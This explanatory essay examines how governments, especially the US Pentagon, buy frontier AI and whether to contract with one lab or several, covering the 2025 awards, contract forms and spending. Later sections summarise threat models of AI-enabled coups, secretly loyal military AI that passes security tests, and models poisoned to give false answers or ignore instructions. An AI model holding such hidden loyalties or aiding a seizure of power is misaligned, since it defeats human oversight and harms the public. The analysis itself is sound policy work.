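# One Lab or Several: How Governments Should Buy Frontier AI

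## How governments buy frontier AI, and the Pentagon's four awards of July 2025

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time and the systems built on them. A few private companies, called labs, train these models. The best known in the United States are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A government that wants such models for its offices, hospitals or armed forces has to buy them from a lab or a reseller, and decide whether to depend on one lab or hold contracts with several.

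The most prominent case is the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War or the Pentagon. In June and July 2025 it signed separate agreements with all four of those labs, each worth up to $200 million. Of the possible $800 million, the Pentagon committed about $8 million at signing. It was already getting some of the same labs' models through other companies' products. How much the awards amount to depends on what a state buys when it buys AI, and under what kind of contract.

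### The layers of a purchase

The core of any purchase is a model: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, or one of the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Labs sometimes make special versions for governments. Anthropic built the Claude Gov family for national security agencies, and OpenAI offered the Pentagon custom variants alongside its ChatGPT Gov, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*.

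The model has to run in a data centre, and the state usually rents that capacity as a cloud service. Claude Gov runs on Amazon Web Services, and OpenAI's models run on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Google trains models and sells cloud services, so a single contract with Google can cover both.

Software running on top of the cloud connects a model to maps, intelligence feeds and personnel files. Companies that build labs' models into the systems officials use are called integrators. The largest in American defence is Palantir, a data analytics company, which built the Maven Smart System. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes Maven as the Pentagon's flagship AI software for command and control and for combining intelligence, and reports that the department's leaders have ordered that it become a formal, permanent programme.

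Finally, a vendor needs security approval, which the Pentagon grants network by network. Its cloud environments are rated by "Impact Level". Level 6 handles information classified up to Secret, and Level 7 handles more sensitive material. Approval at one level does not carry over to the next. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* explains that the custom ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal site for AI tools, is approved for unclassified work. Legal permissions are also granted separately. OpenAI needed a further agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need yet another.

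A lab without its own approvals can reach government users through a company that has them. Microsoft's OpenAI-based services on Azure were cleared at the highest classification level months before the Pentagon gave OpenAI a direct award, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Claude reached classified networks inside Palantir's software. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Claude came into wide use in the department because of the Palantir route; the $200 million agreement was a separate route.

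A state can therefore have several vendors at one layer and a single vendor at another. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon completed its awards to four labs. On 31 July the Army folded 75 contracts into one enterprise agreement with Palantir, which the U.S. Army (2025) presented as the framework for its future software and data needs. An Army unit may soon have been able to use all four labs' models, but through one company's software.

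Longer lists of vendors need the same sorting. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its Level 6 and Level 7 networks. Warren (2026), a US senator's letter to the defence secretary, lists them: SpaceX (which had by then absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly sell cloud services to the military. That leaves perhaps four companies that mainly offer models, and only those could replace one another if one dropped out.

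### Forms of contract

Four contract forms come up repeatedly in American purchases of AI.

The simplest method is the sole-source award, a contract that an agency gives to one vendor without competition. In September 2025 the Program Support Center, an office of the US health department, awarded the company Anata up to $3.7 million for a pilot system that uses a language model to review and redact documents requested under freedom-of-information law. HigherGov's *75P00125C00030*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, gives the usual justification, which is that the government believed only one company could supply the product.

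Under a multiple-award contract, several vendors win a place and then bid against each other for each order, so competition continues for as long as the contract runs. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the daily notice that announced three of the four AI awards, also includes a clear example of this arrangement. Two small firms, Triple Cities Metal Finishing and Milspray, "will compete for each order" under a $9.8 million Army contract for refinishing services.

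The four labs' awards instead use prototype "other transaction" agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* defines this type of agreement as a flexible but legally binding instrument for funding research and prototypes, free of some of the regulations on traditional contracts. These agreements are attractive because they are faster, but critics object that fewer rules leave more room for favouritism. One expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that they are a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals.

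If an agency chose a prototype's maker competitively and the prototype succeeds, US law lets the agency give the same company the production contract with no further competition. This less obvious feature of prototype agreements matters more for the choice between one lab and several. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), which announced OpenAI's award, also lists an example. The Navy gave the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton a sole-source contract worth up to $96 million for wireless networks for civilian mariners, under the exception for follow-ons to prototype agreements. So four prototype agreements could lead to four production contracts, or to one large contract that no other company can bid for.

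Agencies can also buy from a government-wide price list. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, runs a programme called OneGov in which it negotiates software prices directly with makers. Any agency can then order on those terms, but none has to. One such deal, planned to take effect on 1 October 2026, gives agencies 27 months of discounted access to ChatGPT, with charges based on use. Some earlier OneGov offers cost a dollar.

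### Ceilings and commitments

The headline figure for a government contract is nearly always the ceiling, the most the agency may spend. The obligation is the amount the agency has legally committed to pay, and it can be tiny at signing. On 14 July 2025, the Air Force announced a $464 million contract with Alutiiq Operations Services to maintain an air base and obligated $15,000. A month earlier, it had set a ceiling of $2.18 billion for new avionics in training aircraft and obligated $8.8 million. Such gaps are normal because the agency orders work as it needs it and obligates money with each order.

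Each of the four labs' agreements had a ceiling of $200 million and an initial obligation of $1,999,998, about one per cent of the ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, last modified at the end of March 2026, lists the total obligated under OpenAI's agreement as $1,999,999, one dollar more than the initial amount.

US Cyber Command signed a one-year, $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for training on an AI platform, and HigherGov lists it as fully funded from the first day. On paper, this training deal committed more money than OpenAI's award with a $200 million ceiling. The Pentagon may have paid OpenAI more in total, because money for the same models can flow through Microsoft's contracts or through contracts that public databases leave out. But the ceilings are a poor guide to how much business any lab has won.

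The May 2026 agreements have no published ceilings. The Miami Herald reported that the Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying each company, and that an official said some had active contracts while others had only agreements, with formal contracts to come.

### The awards of June and July 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made all four awards. (The office became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence".) OpenAI received the first on 16 June 2025 and launched a government business the same day. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* lists some of the uses OpenAI had in mind, including analysing purchasing and programme data and supporting cyber defence.

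Anthropic, Google and xAI followed on 14 July, xAI under the name AIQ Phase LLC. The official notices for the four are nearly identical. Each lab was to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities to address critical national security challenges" in warfighting and in "enterprise" work, the Pentagon's word for its office and business functions. The four agreements also have consecutive numbers, which suggests that CDAO prepared them as a set, though it announced OpenAI's a month before the others.

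Sources differ on how long the agreements run. The notices estimated completion in July 2026. Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* gives its end date as 14 July 2027. OpenAI's was originally due to end in June 2026, but an amendment added a year. Most likely, the agreements cover a first year of work with an optional second. That would fit Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, which noted that the total would reach $800 million only if CDAO exercised every option on every agreement.

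In its announcement, CDAO (2025), the office said it wanted the labs to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of steps rather than only producing text for a person to act on. It also hoped to give the military broader experience with frontier models and the labs a better understanding of military needs. It described the awards as part of a "commercial-first" approach, meaning that the Pentagon would adapt products already on the market before paying for custom ones. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted the next day that the office had not said which missions the work would serve.

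CDAO did not explain why it chose four labs rather than one. Its announcement doesn't mention using competition between the labs as leverage or keeping a backup supplier. The closest it comes is a line about using the whole government's buying power, which refers to a partnership with GSA. The Pentagon made the argument that several suppliers protect it from "vendor lock" (dependence on a vendor because replacing it would cost too much) when it announced the May 2026 agreements, after it had broken with Anthropic. Officials may have had this in mind all along. Still, the 2025 awards are weaker evidence than later accounts suggest that the Pentagon was deliberately buying comparable models from several labs so it could choose between them.

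The four labs also offered somewhat different things. Google's offer included its own AI chips, hosted in its cloud, and systems cut off from the internet that were already approved for Secret and Top Secret work. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, described the award as covering both AI and cloud. Anthropic's offer centred on Claude Gov and on prototypes that the company would adjust using the Pentagon's data.

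The sums were small for the labs as well. Breaking Defense noted that OpenAI had just reported revenue running at $10 billion a year. The full $200 million, if spent in a single year, would have been two per cent of that, and the initial $2 million 0.02 per cent. The money is therefore unlikely to have given the Pentagon any hold over the labs.

### The contract records

For a year the public knew little more than this. In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The papers cover the four original agreements and some later amendments, and the government had heavily redacted many of them.

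The labs agreed to do much more than sell software. Their prototypes were to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces, in areas ranging from logistics and intelligence to automated decisions. All four agreements also provide for the Pentagon and the labs to share information with each other. The Pentagon may give the labs datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the labs give it access to their best models, briefings on how those models perform and where the technology is heading, and feedback on its AI strategy. Engineers and policy experts from each lab were to join officers in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on deploying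 it responsibly.

The labs were also to forecast risks, including those of their own upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work. The same concern applies to advice on strategy, since a lab that advises a ministry on how to adopt AI helps write the specification for its own next sale. Having four advisers may reduce the problem, because officials can compare their advice, but the problem remains where all four would gain from the same advice, such as "adopt more frontier AI".

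Amendments later added to what the labs had to deliver, but the descriptions of the new items are redacted. Early in 2026 the Pentagon sought terms for using the models on classified networks. Anthropic refused the terms and fell out with the Pentagon, while the other three labs signed. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which is entirely redacted. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but their agreements for classified networks, which the government had not yet released, may contain one.

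The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported a version of OpenAI's contract that called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that seldom decline a request. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract leaves it out. Even by that account, the Pentagon asked for such models. It is unclear what it got instead, because the matching passage in the February amendment is also redacted.

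### How much the US government spends on AI

The four awards are a small part of federal AI spending, which is large and badly measured. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) examined 1,743 federal AI contracts. Dawson, Denford and Desouza's summary of the work, *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026), puts obligations at $7.2 billion, up from $675 million in their 2024 count, and the contracts' potential value, or ceiling, at $91.8 billion, up from $4.6 billion. These totals cover contracts that run over several years and are not annual budgets. Agencies had obligated about eight per cent of the potential value.

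The Pentagon accounts for 98.9 per cent of the potential value. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) puts the next largest buyers, the Commerce Department and the health department, at $197 million and $138 million, and finds AI contracts at only 28 of 441 federal agencies. American evidence about buying AI is therefore mostly about one very large military customer, and a small country's health ministry should be careful about drawing lessons from it.

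The growth figures depend on which contracts count as AI. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), by the market-research service GovWin IQ, found $5.6 billion in obligations over three fiscal years and growth of just six per cent in that time. By that count, the market was already large before the labs entered it, whereas the Brookings count shows almost no market at that point.

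The vendors with the largest totals in the Brookings data are Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, none of which trains frontier models. They presumably pass some of the money on to labs whose models they use, but no public figure shows how much. As far as outsiders can tell, most federal AI money goes to integrators and service firms, and the choice of lab affects a modest share of the spending but much of what the finished systems can do.

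### Three positions

Supporters of a national champion argue that a government should give one lab, preferably a domestic one, enough money, data and access to make it the country's main supplier. Supporters of a multi-vendor strategy argue that a government should buy comparable models from several labs, so that it can bargain over price and terms and keep working if one lab fails or refuses. Others argue that the number of vendors matters less than the government's ability to leave any of them, which depends on its contractual rights, the law, and having staff who understand what it has bought.

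## The case for backing one lab

Backing one lab means different things in different countries. The United States has several labs at or near the frontier, so its government would have to choose one, and the others would go on training models for other customers. Most countries have one domestic lab at best (France's Mistral is the usual example), so their governments must choose between sustaining that lab with public contracts and buying from abroad.

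Most writing in favour of one lab concerns the United States, and much of it goes beyond procurement. The best-known example is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast, though he also calls the project the only sane option. He doesn't think it requires nationalisation. The labs might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies.

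The merger has not happened. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which compares his forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026, finds that most of the technical ones are on track, but that the labs have not merged and Congress has not provided trillions. Some of his deadlines have not yet passed, and people are still discussing the idea. In October 2026 The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described to employees three proposals for developing AI safely. According to Long's account of the story for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, one of them would in effect merge the main labs into a body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Altman preferred an international inspectorate.

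A government contract changes who supplies the state but, unlike a merger, doesn't change who builds frontier models. If the Pentagon had signed with OpenAI alone in 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI would have kept their researchers, chips and private customers. The arguments for a national project therefore apply to procurement only if a contract changes where sensitive models and data are kept, or how much the chosen lab can do.

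### Security at one site

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In *lock down the labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that private labs cannot protect their weights or research secrets from a determined foreign intelligence service. Real protection, in his view, would take:

- data centres with no outside connection, guarded like military bases
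- researchers who hold security clearances and work in secure rooms
- close scrutiny of every hardware supplier
- approval from more than one person before anyone runs code
- constant test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body.

Some of the security needed to protect model weights requires powers that only a state has, such as threatening to imprison people who leak. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought that China could probably steal the weights even after a private lab ran a crash security programme, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that getting the probability below 10% would take, more or less, a government project. One unnamed expert is weak evidence for a specific number, but *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also finds that the labs' security falls far short of what they would need to withstand attacks by hostile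 states.

The length of the list is an argument for backing a single lab, because every additional lab needs everything on it. A government with few people who can do this work may do it well for one lab but badly for four. Rivalry adds to the problem, because a security measure that slows research by 10 per cent could make a lab fall behind its competitors, even though the country would be better off if every lab accepted the delay.

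Part of this does apply to procurement. Aschenbrenner insists that the data centres where finished models answer requests need the same protection as those where labs train them. A state that runs four labs' best models on classified networks therefore has four sets of weights to guard. Each lab may also receive military data and briefings, which would give more people access to secrets. With one vendor, the state would have fewer copies to guard and fewer people to vet. But the labs it passed over would still keep their weights in their own data centres, and an exclusive contract with a competitor would not protect those weights.

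It is also unclear whether one site would be safer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that a single project would be harder to steal from, but adds that it would attract earlier and more serious attacks and, if big enough, could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small projects. The government could also provide or require strong security at several labs. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that wants US labs to be able to reach the highest of five security levels within three years. If the task force succeeds, much of the security case for choosing one lab would no longer hold.

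### Pooled computing power and talent

Aschenbrenner wants a single effort to gather the best scientists and "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that train AI models). Belfield (2025) gives the economic reasoning in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run cost $10–100 million in 2024, counting only the share of the hardware's cost that the run used up, and expects this to reach $10–100 billion within a decade if past trends continue. Building the cluster of chips costs roughly ten times as much as the run. If more computing power keeps producing better models, as Belfield assumes, two half-size projects will each produce a worse model than one full-size project. European countries created CERN for a similar reason, when particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small states.

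Belfield favours consolidation in a US-led allied project over a national champion. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria, and the allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy. The national project comes first only on security, and is ranked worst for the risks of state misuse of the AI, provoking a race and conflict. Belfield bases these rankings on judgement rather than measurement and presents them as a contribution to an open debate.

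The argument for pooling money in one lab is strong for smaller countries, because a government that splits a modest budget between two home labs will probably get two weak models. But at the costs Belfield projects, most of these governments could not keep even one lab at the frontier, which gives them a reason to join an allied project instead of funding a national champion.

People are harder to pool than chips. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026) draws on several years of technical work at a frontier lab to argue that labs are "fickle and temperamental beasts", unlike the steel foundries that governments have commandeered in the past. Researchers whose lab loses out, or merges against their wishes, can resign. Forethought argues that a centralised project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, which could cancel some or all of the speed gained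 from pooling chips.

Contracts of the present size would concentrate very little computing power. The Pentagon's initial $8 million for all four labs would not have paid for the cheapest frontier training run in Belfield's 2024 range. The full $800 million, given to one lab, would cover eight per cent of the cheapest run Belfield projects for the 2030s. A government would have to spend on the scale of a major weapons programme to concentrate its country's computing power through procurement.

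### Paying once for integration and approval

This argument is the closest to the reasoning behind ordinary purchasing, and it doesn't depend on any forecast about AGI. Before an agency can use a lab's model for sensitive work, the lab needs network approvals, engineers with clearances, and connections to the agency's data. The agency also has to test the model on its own tasks and train its staff. Most of these costs are the same whether ten people use the model or ten thousand, so an agency that buys from four labs may pay them four times.

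People who work with one model for years also learn where it tends to go wrong. A lab that expects to keep the contract has a reason to build special versions and send its engineers to work alongside users.

How much the state saves by backing one lab depends on how the models are delivered. If each lab brings its own cloud and needs its own approvals, the saving could be large. It is smaller if several labs' models run inside one integrator's software, as Claude did inside Palantir's, or on a cloud the state has already approved, because the state then pays much of the cost only once.

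### One company to hold responsible

Aschenbrenner argues that a technology as militarily important as nuclear weapons needs a clear chain of command that ends with an elected government, and that no company's chief executive should control it alone. A more modest version of this argument for procurement is that, with one lab, there is one contract and one set of duties, and the lab cannot blame another when a model fails.

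*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what close supervision of a single project could involve, without taking a position on whether to have one. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or refuse the training of each new model. Developers would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue before each new stage, and technical staff and leaders could call an emergency halt. It would be hard to run all these controls at four competing companies.

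The labs also have different rules for when to repeat tests for dangerous abilities. Hastings-Woodhouse compares how much "effective compute" (training computing power, adjusted for better methods) may grow before each lab has to test again. The threshold was a doubling in OpenAI's framework, a fourfold increase in Anthropic's and a sixfold increase in Google DeepMind's. A government that relied on all three would get warnings at different points. But it could write the same testing schedule into every contract, so this is more a reason for consistent contracts than for a single lab.

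A state that chooses one lab still has to deal with the cloud company and the integrator as well, so the blame for failures can still be shared. A single main contractor may also perform badly. Belfield's preferred model for an allied AI project is the F-35 fighter programme, which the US and its allies run with Lockheed Martin and which he concedes is notorious for cost overruns and delays. To hold a company responsible, the state must be able to penalise it, and a state with no other supplier has few penalties it can use without harming itself.

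### A lead large enough to allow caution

Labs in a close race have a reason to skip safety work, and theorists have built formal models of such races. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years over China would leave a reasonable margin for making advanced AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. Rival Western labs could not easily agree to "spend some of our lead" on caution, but a merged project could decide to. According to Long, Altman told employees that OpenAI could not give way while it was competing, which suggests that the pressure is real.

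Forethought agrees that a single Western project would probably reduce racing among Western labs. It is much less sure that the project would reduce racing with China, which might centralise its own efforts in response and try harder to steal the weights. Competition can also improve safety, because labs have an incentive to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Given these considerations and the danger of concentrating so much power in one project, Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good.

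For procurement, this is the weakest of the five arguments. An exclusive government contract would slow the favoured lab's competitors only if it were large enough to matter to them, and the 2025 awards were far too small for that. The other labs would stay close behind, and the favoured lab would be under as much pressure as before. In a smaller country the argument hardly applies, since the home lab is not in the lead.

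### Picking the wrong lab

The main objection to backing one lab is that the state may choose badly, or that the lab it chooses may later fall behind. In September 2024 Belfield expected the next round of frontier models to come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Ten months later the Pentagon's four labs included xAI but not Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Google DeepMind went through a major restructuring in August 2026, after delays to its models and a series of prominent departures. A government that had backed only Google would have had to wait out the delays, though Google could still have been a good choice, since labs can recover.

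A lab with excellent models can also run out of money. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months as newer ones appear, so labs have little time to earn back the cost. It proposes turning the two companies into public laboratories if investors abandon them. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership whether or not that happens. Both proposals concern who should own the labs, not how many the state should buy from, but a government that backs a single lab might have to rescue it if it failed.

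Supporters of backing one lab can reply that the choice need not be permanent. The state could pick one lab for two or three years and then hold a new competition open to all labs. It would have one site to secure and one company to supervise at a time, without relying on the same company for decades. Belfield's plan for an allied project is similarly cautious. It starts with a pilot, increases investment based on the results, and brings in the remaining projects only later.

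Reopening the choice of lab gives up some of the integration that made relying on one lab attractive. Suppose that approving and connecting a new lab takes nine months. If a new lab wins a three-year contract, a quarter of the term passes before its model is fully in use, and the state has to keep paying the old lab in the meantime. With a two-year contract, the share rises to more than a third. Short contracts suit models that age in months, but they leave less time to benefit from integration. The chosen lab would also have less reason to build special versions for a customer it might soon lose.

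The new competition may not be very open either. The existing supplier has its approvals, cleared staff and years of experience with the agency's data. Officials could reasonably keep it even if a competitor's model were somewhat better, and competitors who expect this may not bother to bid. The American rule on follow-on production contracts makes this worse. The state could keep the next competition open by paying a second lab to maintain its approvals and cleared staff, but it would then pay for integration twice, the cost it hoped to avoid by choosing one lab.

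For a country with a single home lab, a new competition means inviting foreign labs to bid. If the government supported the lab to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, the lab has little reason to fear losing. The government could instead end its support if the lab's models trail the frontier by more than a set amount, but it would then have to buy abroad.

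## The case for contracts with several labs

A government that holds contracts with several labs doesn't have to guess which of them will be ahead in two years. Buying from several vendors became official policy for American defence and intelligence agencies in June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He gave agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly take on the best models from several vendors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum blames a Biden-era policy, which is only partly fair, since the military's dependence on Claude lasted well into Trump's term.

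Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is the most active defender of buying from several labs. He took a leading part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. But Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported his view that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute.

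### Following the lead as it moves

Michael asked reporters to imagine that the Pentagon's only model had been Gemini, or another model that had fallen behind. He said the leader changes every month, and maybe every week. If four labs each led equally often, a government with a contract with only one would have the best model a quarter of the time, while a government with contracts with all four could always have it.

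It would also have to put new models into use quickly, because a leading model may fall behind before it gets through security approval. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set an "AI model parity" rule in January 2026, under which vendors' latest models should reach military users within 30 days of public release.

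Models also differ in which tasks they do best. Michael has said that Claude was particularly good at coding and xAI's model at handling real-time content. By September he was saying that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok faster than both. Michael was defending his own decision, and he gave no measurements to support these impressions. In Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026), Rand Waldron, an executive in Oracle's cloud business, doubted that one model would be best at writing code, analysing data, managing supply chains and choosing targets. Oracle rents out the cloud capacity to run models, so it gains if the Pentagon wants many of them, but the claim is plausible.

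Michael's reasons conflict slightly. In March, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*, he argued that the four labs' models were proving largely interchangeable, so replacing Claude would cause little disruption. If he is right, the second-best model is nearly as good as the best, and always having the leader is worth less. Having several models is worth more if they differ, but moving a task from one to another will then take more work. Michael also expects that the models may converge, and said the Pentagon should ideally start with every option and then perhaps narrow the list.

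The choice of model may also matter less than how well the agency connects it to its other systems. One official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer what took four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil was not connected to their inbox or to other software. Adding a fifth or sixth model to the site would not create those connections.

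### A supplier that refuses or fails

Michael says he became alarmed in January 2026, when American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic calls the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon saw it as a possible threat to their access. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that Michael feared the software might go down during the next such operation, or a safeguard might make the model refuse. He took this concern to Hegseth, and the department's leaders realised that they had no alternative. Michael also worried that someone at a lab could "poison" a model by training it to give false answers or ignore instructions, though he offered no evidence that anyone had.

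By then the Pentagon had held agreements with four labs for six months, yet Ma describes Claude as the only model authorised in classified settings until shortly before March 2026. Microsoft's OpenAI services were in fact cleared too, but a cleared model still has to be connected to the systems that officers use. Michael said in May that this work had kept him from simply turning on other models, and he promised that the department would "never again" depend on a single model.

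A working backup can greatly reduce the time a government is left without service. Suppose each lab's service is down one per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If two labs fail independently, both will be down at once for less than an hour a year. In practice the failures will often have a common cause, because both models may run on the same cloud or inside the same integrator's software. Labs with similar policies will also refuse similar requests, so their refusals are not independent either. A second lab helps against a poisoned model only if someone compares the two models' answers.

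Supporters expect lower prices to offset some of the cost of integrating a second lab, because a lab that can lose the work is less free to charge more.

### Influence over the state

A sole supplier can influence a government without refusing it anything. Officials who know they can't replace a lab will hesitate before they fine it, regulate it or reject its advice. They also can't compare its advice with another lab's.

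According to Toh and Mullins (2026) in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Michael concluded from the dispute that no single company should control the military's rules and policies. He believes elected leaders should set those rules, within the law.

Contracts with more labs may not be enough to reduce one lab's influence. Michael acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, while its competitors had been slower to send engineers to work alongside users. A second lab with a contract but no engineers on site would do little to change the first lab's position.

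The Pentagon also has a longer-term reason to want several suppliers. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which announced the eight deals of May 2026, argued that American leadership in AI depends on "a thriving domestic ecosystem of capable model developers". Contracts could help keep such developers in business, but only if the contracts were much larger than those awarded in 2025.

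### From exclusive access to a seizure of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the worry about influence much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Davidson and Hadshar also wrote Forethought's earlier paper on a single Western AI project.

Their starting point is that coups have always needed many people. Soldiers have to hold the streets and officials have to carry out orders, and either group can refuse. During South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, for instance, several military commanders refused orders. The three authors argue that AI much more capable than people could remove this obstacle. One route runs through exclusive access to such AI:

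1. A lab builds AI that can do AI research by itself. Progress speeds up, and a lead of a few months over other labs turns into a very large gap in ability.
2. The lab runs a great many copies of the AI at once. Whoever directs them has the equivalent of a huge expert workforce.
3. Only a few executives or officials can use the strongest systems, perhaps because they have kept them secret for security reasons.
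4. This group uses the AI for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, at a level that nobody outside the group can match.
5. The group turns its advantage into control. It might take over military systems, build weapons of its own, or use an office that one of its members already holds to dismantle the checks on that office.

The paper describes two other dangers that can add to this one. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only those leaders. Someone at a lab could also build a secret loyalty into military AI, so that it passes its security tests and later acts for that person.

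Much depends on how far ahead the leading lab is in the first step. If other labs are only slightly behind, their models can help defend against the hacking and expose the plan, and the advantage may never become large enough to use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably asks anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues answer that the people who would normally refuse or raise the alarm would no longer be doing the work. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* makes the same point with the example of East Germany, where one per cent of the population served as informants on top of the secret police's full-time staff. A government with enough AI could run surveillance without recruiting, paying or trusting those people.

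Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems, and military systems in particular, from several independent suppliers. The benefit is easiest to see for secret loyalties. Suppose each lab's military model has a five per cent chance of having a secret loyalty, independent of the others. If one lab supplies everything, that is also the chance that the entire force answers to someone else. With four labs, the chance of this falls to 1 in 160,000, but the chance that at least one model has a secret loyalty rises to about 19 per cent. Spreading the work therefore helps only if a quarter of the force is too little to seize power and the rest would resist.

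Contracts with several labs do less to address exclusive access. They give the state only the models that labs are willing to sell, while the danger comes from systems that a lab keeps to itself or shares with a handful of officials. The authors therefore also want labs to share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, and governments to build the technical skill to oversee labs. They advise against a single centralised project unless other risks make it necessary.

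### Several suppliers, one buyer

Buying from several labs protects the state from any one of them, but the public may still be at risk from the state's own leaders. *AI-Enabled Coups* includes heads of state and military leaders, as well as lab executives, among the possible plotters. A president who buys from several labs would still control all of the models the government bought.

American officials have tried to make the labs' terms identical. Michael said on a podcast that he wanted all the labs on "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing all four labs to allow "all lawful purposes". Defense One (2026) reported that Hegseth's January strategy ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording within 180 days. Trump's June memorandum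 also directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on.

A lab's refusal also matters less when officials can turn to another lab. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observes that a buyer who dislikes one contract can look for another, and that the Pentagon seems to have done this with OpenAI. A refusal by a sole supplier at least causes delay, while a refusal by one of four may cause none, so a multi-vendor strategy can remove a check on the buyer.

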